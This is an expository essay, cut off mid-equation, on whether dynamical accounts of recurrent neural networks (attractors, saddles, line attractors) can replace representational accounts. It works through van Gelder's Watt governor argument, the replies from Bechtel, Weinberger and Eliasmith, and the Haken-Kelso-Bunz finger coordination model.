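# Dynamical explanations of recurrent neural networks and whether they replace representations

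## Two ways of explaining what a recurrent network does

A recurrent neural network updates its internal state step by step, computing each new state from the previous state and the current input. This feedback gives the network a memory, which suits it to tasks that unfold over time, such as reading a sentence word by word or holding a value through a delay. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network produces the right outputs, but it does not specify how the network should produce them. Sussillo and Barak (2012) observed in *Opening the Black Box* that, for this reason, people often treated trained networks as black boxes.

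Researchers explain what a recurrent network does in two main ways. One is to say what its internal states represent and how the network combines them. For example, some units might record that the last word was "not", and others might use that to reverse a judgement. The other is to describe how the state moves: where it settles, what pushes it, and which directions matter. Neither approach is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that in 1991 Elman traced the path of a small network's state as it processed successive words, and that in 2015 and 2016 researchers examined recurrent networks neuron by neuron and found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

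Researchers disagree about whether describing how a system's state changes can explain what the system does without also describing what the state represents. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that it can, using the governor of a steam engine as his example.

In this debate, "dynamics" means how a network's state changes as it runs with fixed weights. The word can also mean how the weights change during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" for dynamics in this second sense.

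### The update rule and the state space

A simple recurrent network follows the rule

x′ = −x + W tanh(x) + B u

- x is the list of activations, one number for each unit, and x′ is the rate at which they are changing.
- −x is a leak. With nothing else in the rule, every activation would decay to zero.
- tanh squashes each activation into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's firing rate.
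- W is the matrix of recurrent weights. Its entry in row i, column j says how strongly unit j drives unit i.
- u is the input, and B holds the weights through which the input reaches the units.

Sussillo and Barak use this rule but write J for W and allow any squashing function in place of tanh. A computer runs the rule in small time steps, adding a small multiple of x′ to x at each step. Some networks have a rule that gives the next state directly, and nearly everything below also applies to them.

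A network of 200 units has 200 activations at any moment. These are the coordinates of a point in the network's state space, which has one axis per unit. As the network runs, the point traces a path through this space. Neuroscientists treat recordings from many cells the same way. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, describes gathering all the signals into a single point, the state of the nervous system. For a given input, the network's update rule assigns every point in the state space an arrow that gives the direction and speed of movement from there. A dynamical explanation describes these arrows and how the network's state follows them, much as a chart of a lake's currents shows how a leaf would drift.

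### Fixed points, attractors and saddles

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A single unit that excites itself with weight w is enough to show the main cases. Its state x follows x′ = −x + w tanh(x) + u, where u is the input. With u = 0 and w = 0.5, the only fixed point is x = 0, and the unit returns to it from any starting state. This fixed point is an attractor, which is a state or set of states to which nearby states return. If w is 2, x = 0 is still a fixed point, but the slightest disturbance moves the unit away from it and toward one of two new attractors near 1.9 and −1.9.

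Between those weights, at w = 1, the landscape's single valley split into two with a ridge between them. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of attractors as an input or parameter varies. Inputs can cause one too. With w at 2, a steady input above about 0.53 removes the negative attractor. The state then moves toward the positive side, and if the input lasts long enough to carry it past zero, it stays there after the input ends. The unit therefore acts as a switch that stores the sign of the last strong, sustained input.

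The Jacobian, the matrix of local rates of change at a state, helps distinguish hilltops from valleys in large networks. It gives a linear approximation of the dynamics near that state. For the rule above, its entry in row i, column j is W_ij(1 − tanh²(x_j)), with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. A small displacement shrinks along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, grows along one with a positive eigenvalue, and persists along one with a zero eigenvalue. (A complex eigenvalue adds rotation, and the sign of its real part determines whether the displacement grows or shrinks.) For the single unit with w = 2, the Jacobian is a single number, equal to 1 at the hilltop and about −0.83 at each attractor.

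In a network with more than one unit, a fixed point can attract along some directions and repel along others. Such a point is called a saddle. It is like a mountain pass, where the ground rises to peaks on two sides and falls to valleys on the other two. Sussillo and Barak give a two-dimensional example, x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂, which has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. The eigenvalues at the origin are about 0.37 and −1.37, so states from a wide region approach the saddle along the shrinking direction and leave along the growing one. The side on which they arrive determines which attractor they reach. In a high-dimensional network, a saddle with many shrinking directions and one growing direction can funnel a large volume of states toward one of two outcomes.

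### Line attractors, slow points and manifolds

A switch holds one of two values. To hold a graded quantity, such as a running total, a network can use a line attractor, which is a continuous line of fixed or slow points. The network's state is pulled toward the line from the sides but moves little or not at all along it. Similarly, a marble in a level gutter rolls to the bottom from either side and then stays wherever it lands along the gutter.

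Two units are enough to form a line attractor. Suppose every entry of W is 0.5 and the activity is small enough that tanh(x) is almost equal to x. The difference between the two activations then decays with eigenvalue −1, while their average has eigenvalue 0 and stays constant. If the activations start at 0.3 and 0.1, both move to 0.2.

They do not stay at 0.2 forever, because tanh(x) is slightly smaller than x and the average slowly decays. From a starting value of 0.1, it loses about 3 per cent in ten units of time. States that change so little that they act as fixed over the length of the task are called slow points. Whether a point counts as slow therefore depends on how long the task lasts. *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, a study of networks that remember an angle, counts its slow points among the fixed points and sorts them by the signs of their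 eigenvalues.

Sussillo and Barak state when a linear approximation around a slow point is reliable. The displacement from the point has to be large enough for its effect to outweigh the point's residual drift, and small enough for the curvature of the flow to be negligible. Outside that range, the eigenvalues may not describe the network's dynamics well. Researchers find slow points in large networks by numerical search.

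The activity of a trained network seldom covers its whole state space. It tends to stay near a low-dimensional manifold, a curve or surface inside that larger space. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* describes networks whose dynamics follow two rings. When there is no velocity or context input, the position is not changing, so the state should stay where it is. The study therefore looked for approximate fixed points under that condition.

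### Features and circuits

Most interpretability research on language models instead uses representational decomposition, which divides a network's activity into features that carry content and its weights into circuits that act on those features.

A single unit is often a poor candidate for a feature because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for directions in state space, which are weighted combinations of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space, but require it to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under their definition, a direction that is active for negated sentences qualifies only if moving the state along it also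 changes how the network handles negation.

Two hypotheses support the search. According to the linear representation hypothesis in its strong form, a state h is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Projecting the hidden state h onto a feature's direction φ gives roughly the strength of that feature. Under the superposition hypothesis, there are many more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and must overlap a little. This is why sparse autoencoders are popular. They are auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each state from a few of them.

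Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features, whose edges carry information between them, and which together contribute to some behaviour. This definition requires a graph without loops. A recurrent network has loops, so finding a circuit in this sense requires unrolling the network in time, with a copy of every unit at every step and the same weights from each step to the next. The resulting circuit can be correct without showing that the network's state has settled.

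The working assumptions are that a network's states contain features matching concepts, that circuits combine these features, and that a person can follow the resulting algorithm. Barez and colleagues say that the field's core hypotheses lack rigorous proof. Linear probes and steering along single directions support a weak version of the linear hypothesis, on which some concepts have a direction, but some well-documented representations are not linear. Barez and colleagues also cite an argument that features may not exist as explicit objects and may emerge from the dynamics of circuits, which is close to what a dynamicist would say. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, warns that an explanation in terms of familiar concepts may be an artefact of the story the analyst wanted to tell.

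### What a state must do to count as a representation

When we call a state a representation, we claim more than that it varies with something. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) posed what he called the job-description challenge, which is to explain how a physical state actually serves as a representation in the system that contains it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes him as saying that the content has to be "in some way pertinent to how it is used". Responding reliably to a stimulus is not enough. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. Ramsey classes states that respond to a stimulus and pass the effect along as relay circuits or causal mediators.

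His contrast is easiest to see in two imaginary driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped track. The first has rods, and when a wall pushes one inward, the rod turns the wheel away from that wall. The second has a rudder running in a groove, and its front wheels follow the rudder's angle. The groove can steer the car round the track because it has the same shape as the road, so it stands in for the road, while the rods only react to being pushed.

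This standard is a problem for interpretability research because a rod would meet the definition of a feature. The rod's position predicts the wall, and moving it changes the steering. So finding a feature, even a causally tested one, does not settle whether the network represents anything. Ward reports that several philosophers find the standard too high and think Ramsey dismissed detectors too quickly. She herself extends it to states that direct behaviour. A heartbeat reliably distributes oxygen but does not command anything, so she counts a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. The cases that follow use a middle definition, in which a representation is an internal state that stands in for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it.

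### Three verdicts

When a network has both a dynamical account and a representational one, the dynamical account may replace the other by explaining what the network does without saying what its states represent. The one-unit switch is a plausible example. Its two resting values, the ridge between them and the threshold for crossing it explain its behavior completely. Saying that "the unit remembers the sign of the last push" adds little, since one could say much the same of a light switch.

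The two accounts may also be the same explanation in different words. For the pair of units that holds an average, an interpretability researcher would find a feature along the direction (1, 1) whose effect on itself through W exactly cancels the leak, while a dynamicist would find a line attractor along (1, 1) with eigenvalue 0. Both descriptions refer to the same direction and rest on the same arithmetic. Wherever a network behaves linearly, one account can probably be translated into the other in this way, and the two can differ only where the squashing function makes the network's behavior noticeably nonlinear.

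The two kinds of explanation may complement each other by answering different questions about the same network. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* describes how, in hand-built models of the cortex, a circuit mechanism in the connections produces a dynamical mechanism that steers the network's path, and how the link between the two lets researchers predict the effects of changing the circuit.

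The most common position now is that the two kinds of explanation are complementary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations by neurons, features, circuits, population geometry and dynamical trajectories, and concludes that they are "not mutually exclusive" and describe computation at different scales and in different forms. The paper says this at the end of a short survey of methods and does not support it with a worked example. Its first principle is that the choice of explanatory object is a hypothesis to test, which allows that one of the accounts may add nothing for a particular network. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) also calls its dynamical analysis of a recurrent network "complementary", but to methods that score the influence of each input word. Those methods barely examine the recurrent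 part of the network, so they are easy to reconcile with a dynamical analysis.

### Three tests

One test of a dynamical explanation is whether it still works without content labels. "The state moves along a line and stops when the input stops" passes. "The state moves along the evidence axis" does not pass as it stands, because somebody chose that axis by looking for the direction that varied with the evidence. Dynamical papers often name their axes after task variables, and their explanations can still pass if they work without those names.

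Another way to compare the two accounts is to change something and see which one correctly predicts the effect. If the one-unit switch is in its negative state and its input is held at 0.4, it never leaves that state. The dynamical account predicts this from the switch's threshold, whereas the description "remembers the sign of the last input" wrongly implies that the switch will turn positive. A representational account can also make the better prediction, for instance about which answer will change when an experimenter alters one feature and leaves the rest alone. Hu and colleagues caution that, for both kinds of account, an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, because several accounts of its role may fit the same effect. The useful experiments are therefore those for which the rival accounts predict different results.

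The last test is whether the account explains why this network succeeds at this task. Untrained networks and networks that fail also have fixed points and eigenvalues, so listing them does not explain success. An explanation must also connect the network's states to what the task requires. A defender of replacement will say that inputs and outputs are enough to make this connection, because the input moves the network to a fixed point that produces the correct output. A defender of representation will answer that the fixed point helps because it stands in for something no longer present in the input. According to the review of Ramsey's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives a similar reason for accepting the symbols of classical computer models as representations, which is that treating them this way helps explain how the system solves its problems.

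## The Watt governor and van Gelder's argument against representation

The main example in van Gelder's paper *What might cognition be, if not computation?* is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt added to the steam engine in the late eighteenth century to keep it running at a steady speed. Van Gelder argued that the governor does this without representing anything, even though the job seems to require measurement and calculation, and that minds may work in a similar way.

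### Two ways to regulate a steam engine

The speed of a steam engine depends on how much steam reaches it and how much work it is doing, and both vary. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the example of an engine that drives several looms. Connecting another loom adds to the load and would slow the looms already running unless more steam reached the engine. A worker could open the valve when the engine slowed and close it when the engine sped up, but might not react quickly enough.

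Van Gelder compared two ways of replacing the worker. One is an imaginary computational governor, which repeats these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If they do not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that would change it.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

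This device has a separate part for each job, and the parts pass numbers to each other. The number from step 1 represents the speed, because step 2 works on that number and has no contact with the flywheel. Van Gelder argued that representation, computation, repeating a sequence of steps, and division into specialised parts usually occur together.

The other is Watt's governor. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms close the valve and slow the engine, while falling arms open it and speed the engine up.

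### The equation for the arms

The arms behave like a pendulum hanging from a rotating hinge. Their angle θ, measured from the vertical, follows the equation

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′

- θ′ is the rate at which the angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration.
- ω is the speed of the engine, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the speed of the spindle.
- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward push caused by the rotation. It grows with the square of the speed.
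- (g/l) sin θ is the pull of gravity back toward the vertical, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and l is the length of the arms.
- r θ′ is friction at the hinges, which opposes any movement.

At a given spindle speed, the state of the arms is a point in a space with two axes, θ and θ′. At a fixed point both θ′ and θ″ are zero, which leaves sin θ × ((nω)² cos θ − g/l) = 0. Either the arms hang straight down, or

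cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are half a metre long, g/l is about 19.6. At a spindle speed of 5 radians per second, or about 48 turns a minute, cos θ is 19.6/25 and the arms rest at about 38°. At 6 radians per second they rest at about 57°. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the raised position exists only above about 4.4 radians per second. At any speed below that, the arms settle straight down. A bifurcation occurs at about 4.4 radians per second, where the hanging position changes from an attractor into a saddle and the raised position appears as the new attractor.

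To check that the raised position attracts, suppose that something knocks the arms away from it by a small angle ε while the spindle keeps turning at the same speed. Keeping only the terms proportional to ε or its rate of change gives

ε″ = −(nω)² sin²θ ε − r ε′

where θ is now the resting angle. This is also the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are

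λ = (−r ± √(r² − 4(nω)² sin²θ)) / 2

When r is positive, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the displacement dies away. At 5 radians per second with r equal to 1 per second, the arms swing about once every two seconds, and the swings halve in size every 1.4 seconds. Without friction, the swings would continue indefinitely.

This calculation keeps the speed fixed, as if the valve were disconnected. With the valve connected, friction has to be strong enough to stop the arms and the engine from overcorrecting each other. Suppose that near the balance point the engine's acceleration falls by a for every radian the arms rise. With this added to the equation, the standard stability test shows that disturbances die away only if r ω tan θ is greater than 2a. In the example, with the spindle turning at engine speed, a must be below about 2. Above that, the engine speeds up and slows down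 in ever larger swings. James Clerk Maxwell, who analysed governors in 1868, noted that a disturbance can grow or shrink, steadily or in oscillations, and that in a good governor all disturbances shrink.

### Whether the angle stands in for the speed

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine, and he called the natural intuition that it does misleading. He agreed that a representation has to stand in for something, and he gave four reasons why the angle does not qualify as one.

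Van Gelder first argued that standard explanations of the governor describe the spindle, arms and valve without mentioning representations, so the concept seems unnecessary for explaining it. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. His account of representation has three components: the thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on the state because of that information. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the angle of the arms and the valve, respectively. The speed cannot directly move the valve, so Watt added the arms to convert it into an angle that the linkage could respond to. Bechtel says this is the first thing one would point out to someone who did not understand the governor.

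Weinberger explains feedback using a bath with its tap running and its drain open. The equations for the bath's flows have much the same structure as those for the governor. The water rises until it leaves as fast as it enters. Its depth determines the pressure at the drain. That pressure carries information about the depth and determines the outflow, but it would be odd to say that it represents the depth to the drain.

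Bechtel can rule out the bath because he requires more than a chain of causes. Carrying the information must also be the state's function, and a state gets its function from the biological or social selection process that explains why it exists. Watt put the arms in the governor to respond to the speed, whereas nobody put the pressure in the bath to respond to the depth. Bechtel's reply to van Gelder therefore depends heavily on the governor's history. The equation of motion leaves out that history, so it doesn't explain why the governor has arms, but it is less clear that it leaves out anything about how they work. The philosopher Anthony Chemero has argued that, once a formal account of a system is available, anyone who also wants to talk about representations has to explain what they add. For the governor, they seem to add the reason for the design.

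Van Gelder's second reason was that a correlation between two things does not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, but argues that the angle is a representation because the valve also uses it. A critic can answer that the valve does not use the angle as a representation, since it would move in the same way if a separate motor turned the spindle. The arms are much like the rods in Ramsey's imaginary car, and by his standard they are probably a relay.

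Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard argued in 2003 that no empirical test could establish unequivocally whether a system such as the governor contains representations. They found it far too permissive to count a state as a representation whenever its changes match those of the thing it is supposed to represent. In the governor, the height of the balls and the opening of the valve match the speed as well as the angle does, because rigid parts connect all three. If matching were enough, each of them would represent the speed, and the speed would represent each of them. Requiring that some other part of the system use the state narrows the candidates, but people disagree about what counts as use.

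### The lag between speed and angle

Van Gelder's third reason was that the angle of the arms matches the engine's speed only at equilibrium. At other times the arms lag behind the speed while still moving the valve, so he thought it "grossly inadequate" to describe the relationship as a correlation.

The equation confirms that the arm angle lags behind the spindle speed. If the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38° for a moment, which is the resting angle for 5, so anyone reading the speed from the angle would get it wrong. Bechtel does not think this disqualifies the angle as a representation, because an account based on function allows representations to be out of date or mistaken. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if all its alarms were false.

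Nielsen gave a different answer in 2010, which was to solve the equation for the speed:

(nω)² = (θ″ + r θ′ + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ)

The speed therefore corresponds exactly to the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration taken together. Just after the jump to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38° and have not started to move, but they are accelerating at about 5.4 radians per second squared. Putting those values into the formula gives the correct speed of 6. (The formula fails when the arms hang straight down, since it then divides by zero.)

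This shows that the motion of the arms contains exact information about the speed, but in the standard model the valve's opening depends only on the arms' angle. If a representation must be something its user acts on, Nielsen's combination of three quantities is a poor candidate, and the best one is still the angle, which lags behind the speed.

The size of the lag matters too. When the speed changes slowly, the equation implies that the angle trails its equilibrium value by about r/((nω)² sin²θ) seconds, or about a tenth of a second with the figures used above. The angle would then track the speed very well in an engine whose speed drifts over several minutes, but poorly in one whose speed jumps. Weinberger points out that ignoring the lag and treating the angle as a fixed function of the speed makes little difference. The correlation is imperfect, as van Gelder said, but in ordinary running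 the error could be too small to support his conclusion.

### Two quantities that determine each other

Van Gelder's fourth reason, which he called the deepest, was that representation, in which one thing stands for another, is "too simple" a relationship to describe how the engine and the arms interact. The speed of the engine determines how the arms move, and the arms determine how the speed changes, continuously and at the same time. He thought that only the mathematics of dynamics could describe this.

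Bechtel answers that one thing can stand in for another while the two affect each other. For example, when a driver uses a speedometer to hold a steady speed, the car's speed moves the needle, and the driver changes the speed in response. The needle still represents the speed. A defender of van Gelder might say that the driver looks at the needle only now and then. But that would make the difference depend on how often the driver looks, so feedback alone would not rule out representation.

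The engine's speed at a given moment affects how the governor's arms accelerate, and the arms' angle at that moment affects how the speed is changing. Neither determines the other's current value, because both values result from what happened earlier. Unrolling the loop over time gives a chain in which speed affects angle, angle affects steam, and steam affects later speed. Unrolling a recurrent network to find its circuits works the same way.

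The reply is compatible with van Gelder's description. Even if the angle represents the speed, saying so leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know, including how quickly the arms respond, whether they overshoot, and how much friction the governor needs.

### Steps, parts and the smoothness of the model

Van Gelder also argued that the governor performs no computation, because its operation has no distinct steps. Its parts all move smoothly and at the same time, so any division of its activity into separate operations on representations would be arbitrary.

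Weinberger and Allen objected in 2022 that some of this smoothness comes from the model rather than the governor. In the equation for the arms, the speed ω is a constant. Van Gelder introduced this equation by imagining the governor disconnected from the valve, so that the arm angle could not affect the speed. A second equation, which he only outlined, makes the speed depend on the valve. Together, the equations describe a series of snapshots. In each one, the speed is held constant to find how far the arms are from equilibrium and which way they will accelerate. The speed is then updated for the next snapshot. The model also treats the linkage between the arms and the valve as perfectly rigid, so movement passes through it instantly.

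These are choices about what to treat as changing and what to treat as fixed, and they are good ones for studying stability. But because the equations depend on them, the equations' continuous form cannot show that the governor itself has no natural divisions. The voltages in a digital computer's circuits also vary continuously, and engineers can describe them with differential equations, but there are good reasons to divide what the computer does into steps. Weinberger and Allen object to how van Gelder reached his conclusion. They do not show that the governor has steps of this kind, and it is hard to see what those steps would be.

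Dividing a system into steps is different from dividing it into parts. Bechtel says that the governor has three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and mechanical resistance determine the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage determines the opening of the valve. All three operate at the same time, but each makes its own contribution. He compares the governor to fermentation, in which the reactions form loops because some produce substances that others consume. Biochemists can still identify the individual reactions and the enzymes that catalyze them.

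Bechtel calls this mechanistic explanation, and contrasts it with explaining an event by deriving it from a general law and starting conditions. He thinks some dynamical models give the second kind of explanation, and that the two kinds can support each other. The governor can be explained in both ways, since the equation predicts how the arms will move and an account of the parts shows which piece of metal each term describes.

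### Engine speed falls as the load rises

Weinberger shows that the governor lets the engine's speed vary with its load, and that it could not work otherwise. Most accounts, including van Gelder's, say that it keeps the speed constant. At any steady speed, the arms settle at a particular angle, which determines how far the valve opens and so, at a given boiler pressure, how much steam the engine gets. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must open further. It can do so only if the arms drop, and they drop only if the engine runs more slowly.

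The mathematics is short if the valve makes the turning force of the steam proportional to cos θ, so that it equals k cos θ for some constant k. At equilibrium this force has to balance the load P, so cos θ = P/k. Combining this with the resting angle of the arms gives

(nω)² = gk / (lP)

The equilibrium speed is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the load. A 10 per cent increase in load slows the engine by about 5 per cent, and doubling the load slows it by about 29 per cent. In the earlier example, a load 44 per cent heavier would slow the spindle from 6 radians per second to 5. Weinberger describes the dependence as fairly weak and says that claims of constant speed are not far off. But he thinks they obscure the governor's strength, which is matching the supply of steam to the work the engine has to do.

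He reaches this conclusion with causal models, which show what else would change if one quantity were altered. Over short periods, the engine's speed affects the angle of the arms, the angle affects the steam supply, and the steam affects how the speed changes. Over longer periods, once the system settles, the load determines the steam supply, and through it the angle and the speed. Each model is correct for its own timescale. The models also show which experiments would destroy the system being studied. The governor still works if the load or the length of the arms changes, but clamping the arms or forcing the engine to run at a fixed speed breaks the feedback, so the steam no longer adjusts to the load.

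This complicates Bechtel's claim about what the angle represents. At a constant boiler pressure, the settled angle corresponds to the load as precisely as it does to the speed. If a state's content depends on its function, and the governor's function is to match steam to load, the angle might represent the load instead. One reason to favor the speed is that the angle still matches it when the boiler pressure changes. If the pressure rises while the load stays the same, the engine needs less valve opening, so the arms settle higher and the engine runs faster. The same load then corresponds to a different angle. Bechtel's account could probably accommodate either answer, which suggests that the angle's content does little to explain how the governor works.

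Weinberger's analysis also supports part of van Gelder's contrast between the two governors. The computational governor needs a record of the desired speed, which it compares with the measured speed. Watt's governor has no such record and makes no comparison. The length of the arms, the strength of gravity, the steam and the load determine the speed at which the engine settles. Control systems that could hold a quantity at an exact value, like those now used in cruise control, did not arrive until the 1920s. A common design keeps adjusting until the error is gone, and to do this it has to store a running total of the error, whereas Watt's governor stores nothing.

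### From steam engines to minds

In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) agrees with van Gelder that representation is the wrong concept for describing the governor. But he objects that van Gelder gives no good reason to think that a mind resembles a governor.

Van Gelder suggested that cognitive systems might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that underlies the theory of computation. Eliasmith replies that the governor cannot play the same role. A Turing machine is a mathematical object with a formal relationship to a class of other computers, so one can say precisely whether a system belongs to that class. The governor is a single physical device, and no definition specifies which systems are relevantly similar to it. An artificial neuron might be a plausible building block for a brain, but the governor is not. It therefore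 only illustrates the idea that minds could be dynamical systems, which neural network researchers already believed. Van Gelder (1998) defended this idea in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

Van Gelder's 1995 paper included a model of decision-making, the motivational oscillatory theory of Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. It uses differential equations to describe how motivation, consumption, preference and movement toward a desired object affect each other. Van Gelder presented it as evidence that dynamical models could explain high-level thought. Eliasmith points out that the model was about deciding to eat, and that Busemeyer and Townsend described their work as computational and assumed that a neural system carried out the computations. Although the example shows that differential equations can describe a decision,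 the decision may still involve computation.

Eliasmith's most damaging objection concerns representation. Van Gelder recognised that a theory of mind without representations might fail for the same reasons as behaviourism, so he allowed that dynamical models could contain them. A trajectory, an attractor, or even a change in the arrangement of attractors could be a representation. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not count as representational under such a broad definition. He also notes that this concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that representation normally comes with computation and step-by-step operation. If an attractor in a continuous system can represent something, representation can occur without either of them.

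### What survives of the argument

Van Gelder and Robert Port set out a more defensible position in the introduction to *Mind as Motion*, a 1995 collection on dynamical models of cognition. Bechtel quotes them as saying that the states and attractors of a dynamical system can be representations, but that the rules governing its behaviour apply to numbers, whatever those numbers may represent. The governor fits this description because its equation contains an angle, a speed and a few constants, but no term for what the angle stands for. The same is true of the update rule for a recurrent network, which takes in activations and weights. The fact that these rules apply to numbers leaves open whether the network's states represent anything, so it cannot establish the replacement claim alone.

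For the governor, the dynamical account comes close to replacing the representational one. It works without content labels and gives better predictions when the device is changed. Suppose an engineer halves the length of the arms and keeps the load the same, and the governor remains stable. Someone who treats the arm angle as a reading of the speed can work out that the shorter arms will read too low and the engine will run faster. The equations show that the arms will settle at the same angle and that the speed will rise by 41 per cent. The representational account can reach that figure only by using the equation to recalibrate the reading. Bechtel's account still better explains why the arms are there, which matters when asking why a device succeeds at its task. A similar question arises for trained networks, because training keeps the connections that reduce errors and could count as the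 kind of selection that gives a state a function.

The governor is a favourable case for van Gelder, however, because the speed it responds to is always present. Bechtel cites Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's argument that representations are most likely to be needed in tasks such as long-range planning, where behaviour has to take account of things that are absent. Weinberger and Allen make a related point when they compare the governor with artificial agents evolved by Randall Beer and his colleagues, some of which have to remember one object to compare it with another. The governor has no such task. If the spindle stops, the arms drop and swing to rest, and their position soon no longer shows how fast the engine was running.

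## Finger coordination and evolved agents in the dynamicist programme

In 1998, three years after the governor paper, van Gelder proposed the dynamical hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, as a rival to the hypothesis that they are digital computers. To support it, dynamicists needed examples closer to cognition than a steam engine's governor. One was a model of how people coordinate two moving fingers. Others were small recurrent networks that the cognitive scientist Randall Beer and his colleagues evolved to perform simple tasks.

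### The dynamical hypothesis

The hypothesis has two parts. The nature hypothesis is that each kind of cognitive performance is the behaviour of some dynamical system in the agent. The knowledge hypothesis is that researchers can and should understand cognition through dynamical models and the mathematics of attractors and bifurcations. Van Gelder limited both to natural agents, such as people and other animals.

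An obvious objection is that everything is a dynamical system at some level. Van Gelder replied that the hypothesis concerns the highest level relevant to the system's performance. A laptop calculating someone's taxes does not count as a dynamical system in this sense, because its manipulation of symbols explains the calculation, not its voltages. For a neural network, the relevant level may be above the individual units. He suggested that units might matter only because they support attractors that correspond to something cognitive, such as recognising an object.

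Van Gelder defined a dynamical system as a quantitative system, meaning at a minimum that its behaviour depends on the distances between its states. In many systems, the distance the state moves also depends on how much time has passed. In some, such as the governor, a rate of change depends on other rates of change. A recurrent network qualifies because its activations are numbers whose sizes determine how fast its state moves. In his view, a Turing machine does not qualify, because the symbols on its tape differ but none is nearer to another in a way that affects the machine. Its steps come in an order, but names from a telephone directory could label them as well as numbers do.

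Van Gelder thought dynamicists might find representations in parameter settings, attractors or trajectories. He added that a dynamical system need not contain any, and that a small but influential group of researchers managed without the concept. The dynamical hypothesis is therefore compatible with the claim that dynamical explanations replace representations, but does not imply it.

In *What is the dynamical hypothesis?*, Chater and Hahn (1998) objected that van Gelder's definition is broad enough to include Turing machines. If the distance between two states of a Turing machine is the smallest number of steps between them, the machine always moves to a neighbouring state, so its behaviour depends on distance. Time also matters, since computer scientists study how many steps an algorithm takes. And anyone can add rates of change to a list of variables.

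Van Gelder could answer that this distance comes from the machine's behaviour and so cannot help predict it, whereas one can measure the distance between two finger positions without knowing what the fingers will do next. Chater and Hahn's other point is harder to answer. Restricting the definition to continuous systems would exclude Turing machines, but the hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that the mind is continuous. They compared this to claiming that the mind is discrete before Turing and others had worked out what discrete computers can do.

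Beer supported the dynamical approach, but he thought the mathematics of computation and dynamics was too general for an experiment to show whether a mind is a computational or a dynamical system. For him, the question was which approach better explains a particular behaviour, and he thought concrete models would help more than definitions.

### Two moving fingers

If you hold out your index fingers and wag them slowly, you can easily keep up either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers mirror each other, both pointing inward and then both outward. In the antiphase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As you speed up, the antiphase pattern becomes hard to maintain, and the fingers tend to slip into the in-phase one.

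Scott Kelso studied this switch in the laboratory. *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* describes early experiments in which participants held out their forearms and rotated their wrists, one hand facing up while the other faced down, starting slowly and gradually speeding up. At a critical speed the coordination broke down, and the hands quickly settled into the symmetrical pattern. According to *Differing Dynamics of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Coordination*, the switch goes only from antiphase to in-phase as the required speed rises.

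Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a model of this behaviour in 1985. In its best-known form it has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for the in-phase pattern and π, or 180°, for the antiphase pattern. The equation is

φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. The ratio b/a is proportional to the time each cycle takes, so it falls as the fingers speed up.

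Because sin 2φ = 2 sin φ cos φ, the equation can be written as φ′ = −sin φ (a + 4b cos φ). The relative phase stops changing when either factor is zero. The first factor is zero at 0 and π. The second is zero at two further phases where cos φ = −a/(4b), which exist only if b/a is at least 1/4.

The same linear approximation as for the governor's arms shows which fixed points are stable. A small displacement ε from a fixed point follows

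ε′ = (−a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ) ε

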